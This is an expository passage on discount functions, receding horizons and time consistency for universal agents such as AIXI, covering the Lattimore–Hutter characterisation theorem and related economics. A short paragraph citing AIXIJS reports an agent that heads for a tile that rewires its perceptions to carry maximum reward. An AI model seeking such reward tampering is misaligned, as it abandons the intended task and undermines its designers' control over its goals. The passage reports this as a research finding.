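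*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) keeps this approach, leaving any discounting to the environments and considering only those in which every policy has a defined value. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions a stricter rule, under which the $n$th reward must lie between $-2^{-n}$ and $2^{-n}$. The rewards after step $n$ then add up to at most $2^{-n}$, whatever the agent does. The waiting example breaks this rule, because leaving at step 2 gives a reward of 2/3 and the rule allows at most 1/4.

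### Late rewards must vanish for all policies at once

A limit on late rewards that holds whatever the agent does is enough to guarantee an optimal policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, assume a more general version of it. Without discounting, it reads

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\;\sup_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[r_t+r_{t+1}+r_{t+2}+\dots\right]=0 .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ is the expectation when the agent follows $\pi$ from the start, and $\sup$ is the least upper bound over all policies. The condition requires that the most reward any policy could expect from step $t$ on shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. With discounting, discounted rewards replace the plain ones.

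In the waiting example, the late rewards of each individual policy vanish. For instance, an agent that leaves at step 50 gets nothing after that. But for every $t$, other policies wait until long after $t$ and then collect almost 1. The least upper bound is therefore 1 for every $t$, and the condition fails.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the condition holds. They treat two policies as close if they prescribe the same actions for every history up to some late step. Because there are finitely many actions and observations, any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges, meaning that its members agree with a limit policy up to later and later steps. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the least upper bound, so it has a subsequence that converges to a policy $\pi$. Each member of this subsequence agrees with $\pi$ up to some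 step $t$, so their values can differ only by the rewards after $t$. Under the condition, this difference shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so $\pi$ reaches the least upper bound.

The waiting example shows where the proof fails without the condition. The policies "leave at step 1", "leave at step 2" and so on converge to "never leave". Their values approach 1, but the value of "never leave" is 0.

The condition also repairs Hutter's limit construction. If late rewards are negligible for all policies at once, the best value for lifetime $m$ approaches the best value for an endless future as $m$ grows. An action that is best for infinitely many lifetimes is then also best for the endless future. An agent that always takes such actions loses nothing by postponing rewards, because the total reward it could still collect shrinks toward zero over time.

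If the discount weights have a finite sum, the condition holds in every environment, because the total weight after step $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Without discounting, it holds only in some environments. It holds in the slide, but not in an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step, which a universal agent's mixture normally includes. One could build the mixture only from environments that satisfy the condition and give a total reward of at most 1. The mixture would then satisfy the condition too, because its late rewards are a weighted average of theirs, and an undiscounted universal agent would have an optimal policy. But the agent would no longer consider the environment in the waiting example.

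Lattimore and Hutter note that without their condition even nearly optimal policies may not exist. If leaving at step $k$ in the waiting example instead gives a reward of 1 at each of the next $k$ steps, every policy has a finite total, but the totals have no upper limit, so no policy is nearly optimal. They find the undiscounted approach elegant because environments can encode far more complicated preferences about timing than a list of weights can. The practical advantage of an explicit discount is that whoever controls the agent can directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

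### Continuous utility

Wyeth and Hutter reach a similar result for agents that need not receive rewards. Their version of AIXI maximises the expected value of a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each complete history. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, they require $u$ to be continuous. This means that for any infinite history $\omega$, the lowest and highest utilities among histories that share its first $n$ steps both approach $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows. A longer beginning therefore determines a history's utility more exactly.

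Their example of a violation of this is the undiscounted waiting problem, in which leaving at step $t$ gives a reward of $1-1/t$. Let $\omega$ be the history in which the agent waits for ever, so that $u(\omega)=0$. After $n$ steps of waiting, the agent can still get 0 by waiting for ever, or almost 1 by leaving at a very late step. The lowest possible utility is therefore 0 and the least upper bound is 1, however large $n$ is. If the reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, the gap closes quickly, and after ten steps of waiting the agent can earn at most 0.001.

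This condition depends only on the utility function, whereas Lattimore and Hutter's also depends on the environment. The two differ on the undiscounted slide, where late rewards vanish for all policies at once, but the plain sum of rewards is not continuous over all possible reward sequences.

Continuity substantially restricts what an agent can care about. It implies that for some large $t$, a flourishing civilisation that ends after $t$ steps is almost as good as one that flourishes for ever. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* raises this as a reason to hesitate about assuming continuity. An optimal policy can also exist without continuity. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. This function is not continuous, for the same reason as in the waiting example, but pressing the button now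 is an optimal policy.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent with this goal can nevertheless put off pressing the button forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. Their agent acts on what it can prove, and it trusts the proofs of its later selves. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal seems safe, so it does nothing now. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

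In the waiting example, no best policy exists, and the agent is right at every step that leaving later would be better. The paradox differs because the agent misses a best policy that does exist, through a faulty inference in which each self relies on the next to act and none ever does. Removing this trust removes the paradox, but Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent whose proof system cannot establish its own soundness may then be unable to approve even obviously safe changes to itself. Their partial solution uses discount weights with a finite sum. Comparisons between actions then reduce to statements about finite stretches of time, and an agent can trust its successors' proofs of such statements without contradiction.

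## A horizon that moves forward with the agent

A fixed lifetime requires a last step, and an endless sum may leave the agent without a best policy. A receding horizon avoids both problems by always counting the same number of upcoming rewards. At step $k$, an agent with a receding horizon of $H$ steps maximises the expected value of

$$r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_{k+H-1}.$$

At step $k$, an agent with a moving horizon of length $H$ gives the reward $r_t$ a weight $d(k,t)$ of 1 if $t-k<H$ and 0 otherwise. At the next step it drops $r_k$, which it has already received, and adds $r_{k+H}$, which it had ignored until then. In the extreme case $H=1$, the agent is greedy and considers only the next reward.

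Such an agent judges an offer the same way at any age. In the investment example, where it can give up 0.5 now for an extra 0.05 at every later step, it counts $H-1$ later steps whenever the offer comes, so it always accepts if $H$ is 12 or more and always refuses if $H$ is 10 or less. In repeated games, an agent with a long enough window also never reaches a last game in which it stops caring about the result.

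Someone still has to choose $H$. Hutter points out that for any horizon one might pick, some task needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

### Why practical agents use it

The main reason to use a moving horizon is to reduce computation. Hutter calls the method "naive truncation" and notes that chess programs often use it to keep the search tree small. These programs usually add a heuristic reward at the last step of the window to estimate how good the position is.

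Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, faced the same problem when they built the first practical approximation of AIXI. In theory, they write, AIXI can start with a horizon as long as its maximum lifespan and count down. Their program could not do this, because the work in an exact expectimax search grows exponentially with the number of steps. In one of their test environments, a version of the video game Pac-Man with 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations, an exact search over just four steps would cover about $5\times10^{21}$ sequences of actions and observations, even without distinguishing between rewards.

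They therefore used the longest fixed window their computing resources allowed and searched it by sampling. The program simulates one possible future at a time. At each point it has visited before, it favours actions that earned high rewards in earlier simulations, but it also tries rarely chosen ones. When it reaches a new point, it picks random actions until the window ends. It then uses the total reward to update its estimate for every action along the way. With more simulations, the result approaches the best plan for the window, which may differ from the best plan for the agent's lifetime.

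During learning, the windows ranged from 2 steps for a simple form of poker to 12 for a small grid in which the agent can't see its position. In one task, a tiger is behind one door and a pot of gold behind another. The agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and has to stand up before it can open a door. The window for this task was 4 steps, just enough to listen twice, stand up and open a door. A greedy agent would see no benefit in standing up, because the gold comes at a later step.

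Veness and colleagues expected a short window to be good enough in many environments once the agent knows how they work. Learning how they work is harder, because the search selects an exploratory action only if the information leads to more reward within the window. The program therefore sometimes takes random actions.

Even an agent that does no search may need a window. AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, learns to predict the discounted reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. To learn, it has to compare its predictions with the rewards it received. It cannot observe the total over an endless future, but it can add up the rewards of $H$ steps once they have passed. If $H is long enough, the omitted part is negligible.

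### The waiting example with a window of two steps

In the waiting example, leaving at step $k$ gives a single reward of $k/(k+1)$, and waiting gives nothing. An agent with $H=2$ sees two opportunities to leave, the present step and the next one.

| Step | Reward for leaving now | Reward for leaving at the next step | Best plan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | leave at step 2 | wait |
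| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | leave at step 3 | wait |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | leave at step 4 | wait |
| $k$ | $k/(k+1)$ | $(k+1)/(k+2)$ | leave at step $k+1$ | wait |

At step 1, the agent plans to leave at step 2 for a reward of 2/3. When step 2 arrives, step 3 has entered the window with a reward of 3/4, so the agent postpones leaving. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never leaves and earns nothing. Meanwhile, the reward it expects keeps rising and reaches 0.99 at step 99.

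A longer window doesn't help. The reward for leaving rises with every step, so the best plan is always to leave at the last step of the window, $k+H-1$. If $H$ is 2 or more, that step lies in the future, so the agent waits. By then the window has moved forward, so the agent waits again. An agent with $H=100$ first plans to leave at step 100 for a reward of 0.990. One step later it switches to step 101, for a gain of about 0.0001.

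The greedy agent, by contrast, leaves at step 1 and receives 1/2, so the most short-sighted agent of this kind does better than all the others. An agent with a fixed lifetime of $m=2$ makes the same plan at step 1 as the agent with $H=2$, but its window doesn't move, so it carries out the plan and receives 2/3.

The heuristic reward used in chess programs would not solve the problem either. An accurate estimate of what the agent could still get after waiting is close to 1, which makes waiting look even better. If this estimate were added, even the greedy agent would wait forever.

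### A wrong prediction about its own lookahead

The agent keeps expecting a reward that never comes, even though it knows the environment perfectly. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *universal agents and utility functions* traced this kind of inconsistency to AIXI's assumption about its own later planning. When the horizon moves, AIXI assumes that at the next step it will look ahead only to the end of its present window, although it will actually look further.

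The expectimax formula contains this assumption. For $H=2$, the outer maximum chooses the action at step $k$ and the inner maximum chooses the one at step $k+1$. The inner calculation counts only the reward $r_{k+1}$, because the window ends there. It therefore treats the agent at step $k+1$ as greedy, and a greedy agent would leave. But at step $k+1$ the agent actually has a two-step window again, so it waits.

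Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the mixture $\xi$ predicts observations and rewards, while the formula works out the agent's later actions by maximising. An agent that has postponed leaving a million times will still calculate that it leaves at the next step. AIQI doesn't assume that its later actions will be the maximising ones, since it learns from the rewards that followed its actual behaviour. A planning agent that foresaw its own changes of mind would also choose differently. The commenter suggested that the inconsistency may not matter much if the reward within the window is a good guide to the reward over the whole future, but in the waiting example it is a very poor guide.

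### A geometric agent in the same environment

Lattimore and Hutter contrast the $H=2$ agent with one that discounts geometrically, for which leaving at step $k$ is worth $\gamma^k\cdot k/(k+1)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values are as follows.

| Leave at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Discounted value | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.492 |

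The best plan is to leave at step 3. The agent makes this plan at step 1 and still prefers it at step 2, because the passage of time doesn't change the ratios between the remaining weights. At step 3, leaving gives 0.75, while waiting one more step is worth only $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, so the agent leaves as planned.

The same comparison at any step $k$, between $\gamma\,(k+1)/(k+2)$ for waiting and $k/(k+1)$ for leaving, gives the departure rule from the previous section. For any $\gamma$ below 1, the agent eventually leaves, because the increase in reward shrinks towards zero while each step of delay still reduces the value by the same fraction.

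Discounting also makes a short window much less harmful here. Suppose the agent has $\gamma=0.9$ but looks only two steps ahead. At step 1, it compares 0.5 for leaving now with $0.9\times 2/3=0.6$ for leaving at the next step, and plans to leave at step 2. At step 2, leaving now is worth 0.667 and leaving at the next step is worth 0.675, so it waits and leaves at step 3. The agent changes its plan at step 2, but it gets the same reward as an agent that considers the whole future.

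### Two kinds of procrastination

The undiscounted agent that Hutter built by letting the lifetime grow without limit also waits forever in this environment. Its behavior looks the same as that of an agent with a receding horizon, but the two agents rank the possible plans differently.

At step 1, the agent with $H=2$ values the plan "leave at step 2" at 2/3 and the plan "leave at step 3" at 0, because step 3 is outside its window. At step 2, it values them at 2/3 and 3/4. Its objective has shifted, so its ranking has reversed even though it has learned nothing new. The undiscounted agent values the plans at 2/3 and 3/4 at both steps, so it never abandons a plan. It waits because it has no best time to leave.

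If the agent with $H=2$ could bind itself at step 1, it would commit to leaving at step 2 and earn 2/3. The undiscounted agent could also bind itself, but for any step it might commit to, it would prefer a later one.

A small change to the environment separates the two problems. Suppose that leaving at step $k$ still gives $k/(k+1)$ at once, but also gives a bonus of $1/k$ three steps later. The total is then

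$$\frac{k}{k+1}+\frac1k = 1+\frac{1}{k(k+1)},$$

which is highest at step 1, where it equals 1.5. The undiscounted agent now has a best plan, and it leaves immediately. With a window of two or three steps, the bonus always lies outside the agent's view. Such an agent sees only the part of the reward that rises with delay, so it still waits forever. A window of four steps includes the bonus for leaving now, and the agent leaves at step 1.

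### How often the window causes trouble

Lattimore and Hutter note that many programs use a constant horizon, particularly for two-player zero-sum games, and that serious inconsistency seems rare there. They presume that most strategic games don't have a reward structure like the one in the waiting example. Delaying a chess win, for instance, doesn't make it more valuable. But a plain sum of rewards over a window doesn't penalise the delay either. If the agent sees both a win in one move and a win in three, and nothing else in the window differs, the two plans have the same value, and its tie-breaking rule decides whether it finishes the game.

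*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in an environment where a moving window does little harm. At each step, the agent can take a reward of 4 or move along a chain that gives 1,000 every sixth step and nothing in between. The agent knew the environment, searched 10 steps ahead by sampling, and discounted geometrically within that window. At $\gamma=1$ this means no discounting, so the agent has a pure receding horizon. For every tested $\gamma$ from 0.6 to 1, it stayed on the chain and collected 33,000 in 200 steps, the best possible result. Always taking the small reward earned 792.

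The geometric agent's plans still changed. When the agent is five steps from a large reward, the next large reward is 11 steps away and outside the window, so the best plan within the window is to collect the first large reward and then five small ones. One step later, both large rewards are within the window, and the agent plans to stay on the chain throughout. Lamont and colleagues attribute these changes to the cut-off. Because plans near the end of the window are often unreliable, they counted an action as inconsistent only if it differed from the one planned a step earlier. By this test, the geometric agent took no inconsistent actions, since it revised only the distant part of its plan, long before it had to act on it.

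A window that is too short can keep the agent from noticing a delayed reward. In another experiment, the agent had to search at least 7 steps ahead to notice the reward of 1,000. An agent that never sees it takes a reward of 4 at every step. It keeps to its plans and doesn't procrastinate, but it misses most of the available reward.

The edge of the window can also change what the agent does next. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes an agent that searches a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile modifies the agent so that everything it perceives afterwards carries the maximum reward. The agent plans six steps ahead and at first searches normally. When the modifying tile comes within six steps, the agent abandons the search and heads straight for that tile.

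## Time consistency and the discount functions that have it

An agent with a receding horizon drops its plans because the relative weights of its future rewards change over time. Agents with a fixed lifetime or geometric weights don't have this problem. Long before anyone defined a universal agent, economists asked which other weights avoid it.

### Samuelson and Strotz

In Samuelson's 1937 article on discounted utility, a person decides at time 0 how to spend an income up to some later time $b$, and maximises

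$$\int_0^b e^{-\pi t}\,U(x(t))\,dt .$$

Here $x(t)$ is the spending at time $t$, $U$ is the utility it gives, and $\pi$ is a constant discount rate. The factor $e^{-\pi t}$ is geometric discounting in continuous time, with $\gamma=e^{-\pi}$. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) explains that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility from observed spending, and assumed a constant rate for simplicity. Near the end of his article, Samuelson remarked that a person who replans repeatedly, discounting each time from the present moment, will spend exactly as planned at the start. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this form.

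Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what happens with other weights. He noted that a future pleasure can matter more or less because of its distance from the present or because of its date. He might give extra weight to drinking champagne on September 26 because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. Only the first reason changes, growing stronger as the day approaches. In his model, consuming an amount $C$ at date $t$ gives utility $u(C,t)$, which can depend on the date in any way. A person deciding at date $\tau$ multiplies this utility by a weight $\lambda(t-\tau)$, which depends only on the delay.

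Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up and may revise the plan at any time. Under the best plan, an extra unit adds the same weighted utility at every date, since otherwise the consumer could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. Let $u'(t)$ be the utility that an extra unit would add at date $t$, and let $\lambda(s)$ be the weight on utility $s$ periods ahead. At date 0, the best plan makes $\lambda(t)\,u'(t)$ equal for all dates. At date $\tau$, the best plan makes $\lambda(t-\tau)\,u'(t)$ equal for all remaining dates. The same plan can be best at both dates only if $\lambda(t-\tau)$ is a constant multiple of $\lambda(t)$. For this to hold for every $\tau$, the weight must be $\lambda(t)=k^t$ for some constant $k$, which is geometric discounting.

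Strotz also put the condition in terms of years, saying that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

### The exact definition

Lattimore and Hutter asked Strotz's question about the general weights $d(k,t)$. For each step $k$, let $\Pi^*_k$ be the set of all policies that are optimal by the weights of step $k$. A discount is time consistent if, in every environment and for every two steps $j$ and $k$,

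$$\Pi^*_j=\Pi^*_k ,$$

where the comparison covers all histories that have reached the later of the two steps. If the weights have an infinite sum, the definition covers only environments in which late rewards vanish for all policies at once, because optimal policies may not exist elsewhere.

The definition compares policies, and a policy gives an action for every possible history. An agent that planned to turn left but turns right when it sees a roadblock is therefore still time consistent, as long as its original policy was to turn right in that case.

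The condition for time consistency must hold in every environment, so whether a discount function meets it depends only on the weights. Many inconsistent discounts cause no trouble in sequence prediction, where the horizon hardly matters, but a universal agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so its designer can't assume that inconsistency will be harmless.

The definition also requires the two sets to be identical. This is strict enough to make a greedy agent, which counts only the present reward, time inconsistent, even though it never reverses a preference between two plans. At step 1 the agent gives no weight to the reward of step 2, so its optimal policies include some that throw that reward away. Those policies are no longer optimal at step 2.

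### The characterisation theorem

Lattimore and Hutter proved that a discount is time consistent if and only if, for each step $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d(k,t)=\alpha_k\,d(1,t)\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k .$$

A time-consistent agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it ages, but it must not change their proportions. Strotz had stated much the same condition for his own model, in which each weighting must be a positive multiple of the others.

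The proof that the condition is sufficient for time consistency is short. If the condition holds, every policy's value from step $k$ onward under the weights of step $k$ is $\alpha_k$ times its value under the weights of step 1. Multiplying all values by the same positive number doesn't change which are highest, so both sets of weights have the same optimal policies. This is true for every $k$, so any two steps agree on which policies are optimal.

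For the other direction, suppose the discount is consistent. Lattimore and Hutter use an environment in which the agent makes a single choice, at step $k$. It can choose a reward of $r$ at step $t_1$ or a reward of 1 at a later step $t_2$, and all other rewards are 0. At step 1, the agent can already evaluate this choice using its discount weights for that step.

The two weightings must first give positive weight to the same steps. Suppose that step $t$ has a positive weight at step 1 but a weight of 0 at step $k$, and that the agent chooses between a reward of 1 at step $t$ and no reward. Only taking the reward is optimal under the weights of step 1, but both options are optimal under the weights of step $k$, so the sets of optimal policies differ, which contradicts consistency. The same argument works with the two weightings exchanged.

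Now take two steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ with positive weights. By the weights of step $k$, the later reward is better if

$$r<\frac{d(k,t_2)}{d(k,t_1)},$$

and by the weights of step 1 it is better if

$$r<\frac{d(1,t_2)}{d(1,t_1)} .$$

If these two ratios differ, setting $r$ halfway between them makes the two weightings favour different options, so consistency requires the ratios to be equal. Since this holds for every pair of steps, the list of weights at step $k$ is a multiple of the list at step 1.

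For example, suppose an agent gives steps 5 and 6 the weights 0.5 and 0.4 at step 1, but 1 and 0.6 at step 5. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.6, so $r$, which is halfway between them, is 0.7. At step 1, the early reward is worth 0.35 and the late one 0.40, so the agent plans to wait. At step 5, the early reward is worth 0.7 and the late one 0.6, so it takes the early one. If the weights rise over time, $r$ can exceed 1, in which case dividing both rewards by the same number brings them back into the permitted range.

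The environment in this proof is deterministic, and a short program can compute it if $r$ is a simple fraction. An inconsistent discount can therefore go wrong even in a simple environment, given one well-chosen offer.

### Which discounts pass

For sliding discounts, Strotz's result follows in a few lines. Let $w(n)$ be the weight of a reward $n$ steps away. The reward of step $t$ then has weight $w(t-1)$ at step 1 and $w(t-2)$ at step 2, and the theorem requires

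$$w(t-2)=\alpha_2\,w(t-1)\qquad\text{for all } t\ge 2 .$$

Each additional step of delay therefore divides the weight by the same number $\alpha_2$. This is geometric discounting with $\gamma=1/\alpha_2$. When $\gamma=1$, there is no discounting.

A fixed-date discount gives the reward of step $t$ the same weight $\gamma_t$ at every decision step. It satisfies the condition with $\alpha_k=1$ for any choice of the numbers $\gamma_t$. They may fall quickly and then slowly, rise for a while, or be 0 at every odd step. Leike uses this to treat finite lifetimes and infinite discounted futures with a single definition. The theorem also implies that the only other consistent discounts are rescaled versions of these.

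| Discount | $d(k,t)$ for $t\ge k$ | Family | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if $t\le m$, otherwise 0 | fixed-date | yes |
| Receding horizon | 1 if $t-k<H$, otherwise 0 | sliding | no |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$, with $0<\gamma<1$ | both, up to a constant factor | yes |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, with $\kappa>0$ | sliding | no |
| Power | $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$ | fixed-date | yes |
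| None | 1 | both | yes |

Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Economists often use them to describe people who change their minds as a reward comes close. Their sum is infinite, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising them to a power $\beta$ slightly above 1 to make the sum finite while keeping the weights' general behaviour. Power weights also fall more and more slowly, but they depend on the date. An agent that uses them looks further ahead as it gets older.

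Hyperbolic and power weights can be identical at a given step. With $\kappa=1$ and an exponent of 2, both are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 for steps 1 to 4 when the agent is at step 1, so step 3 has 4/9 the weight of step 2. When the agent reaches step 2, the power weights for steps 2 and 3 are still 1/4 and 1/9, and their ratio is still 4/9. The hyperbolic weights depend on the distance from the current step, so they are now 1 and 1/4. Their ratio has dropped to 1/4, which means that an agent using them has become less willing to wait from step 2 to step 3.

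Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proved a counterpart of the theorem for continuous time. The person in his model plans consumption over a lifetime, and their utility may depend on the amount consumed, the date of consumption and the date of the decision. This person is time consistent if and only if the decision date enters utility only as a common factor. The discount rate may then change with age and with the amount consumed, but not with the date on which the person makes the plan.

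Consistency also makes planning easier. Rescale the weights at each step so that the present reward has weight 1, and write $D(k,t)$ for the result. If the discount is consistent, and the weights are positive, then

$$D(j,t)=D(j,k)\,D(k,t)\qquad\text{for } j\le k\le t .$$

An agent can therefore value tomorrow's situation using tomorrow's weights, then discount that value once to get its value today. Programs that plan backwards from the future depend on this step, which computer scientists call the Bellman recursion. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) calls the product rule multiplicativity and describes exponential discounting as the case in which a discount is multiplicative and its weights depend only on the delay. The recursion fails if the weights depend only on the delay but break the product rule.

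### Is exponential discounting the only consistent kind?

Several recent papers state that geometric discounting, also called exponential discounting, is the only time-consistent kind, which seems to contradict the theorem. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study how much inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, can reveal when the agent doesn't discount exponentially. They write that all forms of discounting other than exponential can lead to preferences that change over time, and they cite both Strotz and Lattimore and Hutter for the proof.

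There is no real conflict, because they define a discount function as a function $d(n)$ of the delay alone, so their setting contains only sliding discounts. They test consistency by moving two sequences of rewards $n$ steps further into the future and checking whether the agent still prefers the same one. This test is reasonable for sliding discounts, where their conclusion agrees with Strotz's result, but it does not apply to weights that depend on the date. The papers on universal agents use a wider meaning that includes such weights, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* calls any sequence of nonnegative weights $\gamma_t$ with a finite sum a time-consistent discount sequence.

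*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on scoring a robot's progress on a task, derives exponential discounting from what it calls "time-consistency (or memorylessness)". Its condition is that an additional delay $\Delta$ reduces the weight by the same factor however long the delay already is. The derivation is correct, but the condition is stronger than time consistency, because power weights violate it and still give an agent that keeps to its plans.

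Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) separates three properties that such arguments tend to conflate. Preferences are stationary if, at any one moment, delaying two rewards by the same amount doesn't change which one a person prefers. They are time invariant if the person judges the same delays in the same way at every date. They are time consistent if the person ranks the same two dated rewards in the same way at every decision date. Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. A sliding discount is time invariant by construction, so for it consistency and stationarity are equivalent.

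Each property can also occur without the others. Hyperbolic discounting is only time invariant, and power discounting is only time consistent. An agent that discounts geometrically at every step, but with a different $\gamma$ each time, is only stationary. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 at step 1 and 0.5 at step 2. The agent's weights are exponential at both steps, but at step 1 it gives step 3 a weight 0.9 times that of step 2, and at step 2 only 0.5 times. Geometric discounting is time consistent only if $\gamma$ stays the same from one decision to the next.

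Halevy tested the distinction on students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between an immediate payment of $10 or $100 and a slightly different amount a week later, and made the same kind of choice with both payments several weeks away. When those weeks had passed, they faced the second choice again, with one of the payments now immediate. More than half of the students chose consistently over time, but only three-quarters of these had stationary preferences, as did about half of the inconsistent students. A test conducted on a single date would therefore have misclassified many of the students. The sums were small and the delays only a few weeks, but the results show that time consistency and stationarity differ in practice as well as by definition.

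The same confusion arises over decisions by groups. Suppose two people discount geometrically, one with $\gamma=0.9$ and the other with $\gamma=0.5$, and decide together by averaging their weights. If they restart the delay count at each decision, the averaged weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and so on. The ratio between neighbouring weights rises from 0.7 to about 0.76, so the group is inconsistent. If they instead agree once on the weights $(0.9^t+0.5^t)/2$ for each date $t$ and keep them, the group is consistent, although the more patient member gains influence over time. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) makes the general point that groups can be time consistent without a dictator if they give up time invariance.

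### A changing discount rate

A discount rate can vary with the date without causing inconsistency. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, credit Strotz with showing that "time-variant discount rates imply dynamically inconsistent preferences", but this applies to rates that vary with the delay, measured anew from each decision.

*Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (Rasmusen, 2008) gives the example of a father who plans spending for his eight-year-old daughter in 2008. He discounts at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% a year from 2015 to 2025, because he expects her to become more patient. In 2014 he will still want to use 5% between 2015 and 2016, so he has no reason to change the plan. He would become inconsistent if every year he applied the 10% rate to the next seven years. Rasmusen compares discount rates that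 change by date to interest rates, which nobody expects to be the same every year.

He uses "exponential discounting" for any discounting by date, even if the rate varies, which can confuse readers of other papers. Everything he calls exponential discounting is consistent, but Skalse and Abate use the term in its more common sense, for only one of the consistent kinds. His underlying argument agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. The shape of the weights at one moment doesn't determine whether an agent is consistent, unless the agent is known to use a sliding discount.

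Discount rates that vary over time complicate the agent's task. With power weights and an exponent of 2, the next step's reward counts 1/4 as much as the present one at step 1, but about 98% as much at step 100. The agent may therefore have to act differently in two situations that differ only in the time step, so its policy has to take the time step into account. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares a time-consistent learning method that does so with an earlier method that doesn't. The time-consistent method reached high returns faster and did better overall.

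### Weights that are nearly consistent

A computer has to round its numbers, so even an agent with geometric weights may slightly violate the theorem's condition. Lattimore and Hutter therefore asked how much harm a small violation can do.

They consider an agent that always takes the action that is best by its current weights, without foreseeing that the weights will change. Its regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of what it actually does, with both values calculated by the weights of step 1. To measure how much the weights change between steps $k$ and $k+1$, they add up the changes for all rewards still to come:

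$$\Delta_{k,k+1}=\sum_{i=k+1}^{\infty}\left|d(k,i)-d(k+1,i)\right| .$$

Choose any $\varepsilon\ge0$ for which there is a step $t$ such that no policy can expect more than $\varepsilon$ from step $t$ onward, by the weights of step 1. With the earliest such $t$, the theorem states that

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\Delta_{k,k+1} .$$

This is because a change of plan can't lose much value if the weights have hardly changed. Suppose the agent drops its old plan at step $k+1$. The new plan is at least as good as the old one under the new weights. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the two plans' rewards differ by at most 1 at any step, and the new plan can be worse by at most $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ under the old weights. Adding up these possible losses from step 1 to step $t-1$ gives the sum, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything after that.

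One has to scale the weights sensibly before using the bound. If an agent discounts geometrically and gives the present reward a weight of 1 at every step, $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ is always 1, although the agent never changes its plan. With the equivalent weights $\gamma^t$, all the differences are 0. The bound is then 0 at $\varepsilon=0$ if the environment ends, and otherwise tends to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does.

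Lattimore and Hutter also show that the bound is nearly tight, meaning that it can't be improved much for the worst case. In their example, an agent ignores the reward of the present step and fully counts all later ones up to some last step, say step 101. At each step it can move on without reward or turn off the road and receive almost 1 per step, and later turnings give slightly more per step than earlier ones. At step 1 it plans to turn off at step 2 and collect almost 100. At step 2 it ignores that step's reward, so it prefers to move on and take the next, slightly better turning. It does the same at every turning and receives none of the rewards it counted at step 1. The differences between successive weightings add up to just over 100, and the regret is just under 100.

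### Cutting off a consistent discount

The theorem is useful for agents that can't search the whole future. Take fixed-date weights $\gamma_t$ with a finite sum, and let the agent look only $N$ steps ahead, including the present one. It treats all rewards beyond this window as if their weight were 0. This makes it inconsistent, but between steps $k$ and $k+1$ only one weight changes, because the reward of step $k+N$ enters the window. Since the weights of step 1 ignore everything after step $N$, one can set $\varepsilon=0$ and $t=N+1$. The bound becomes

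$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\gamma_{N+1}+\gamma_{N+2}+\dots+\gamma_{2N},$$

which approaches zero as $N$ grows.

For $\gamma_t=0.9^t$ and a depth of 50 steps, the bound is

$$0.9^{51}+0.9^{52}+\dots+0.9^{100}\approx0.05 .$$

The highest possible value over an endless future is $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$, so the agent loses at most about half a percent by changing its plans. Researchers already knew that a distant cut-off does little harm to a single decision. Lattimore and Hutter showed that the harm also stays small when the agent replans at every step.

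This regret doesn't include the reward the agent misses because it can't see past its first window. The rewards after step 50 also have a total weight of about 0.05. Under the full weights, the agent therefore loses at most about 0.09, or 1% of the maximum.

A depth of 50 is enough here only because the weights fall quickly. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same depth gives a bound of about 24 out of a possible 99, and the agent would have to look about 525 steps ahead to reduce the bound to half a percent. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a depth of 10, the bound is about 2.

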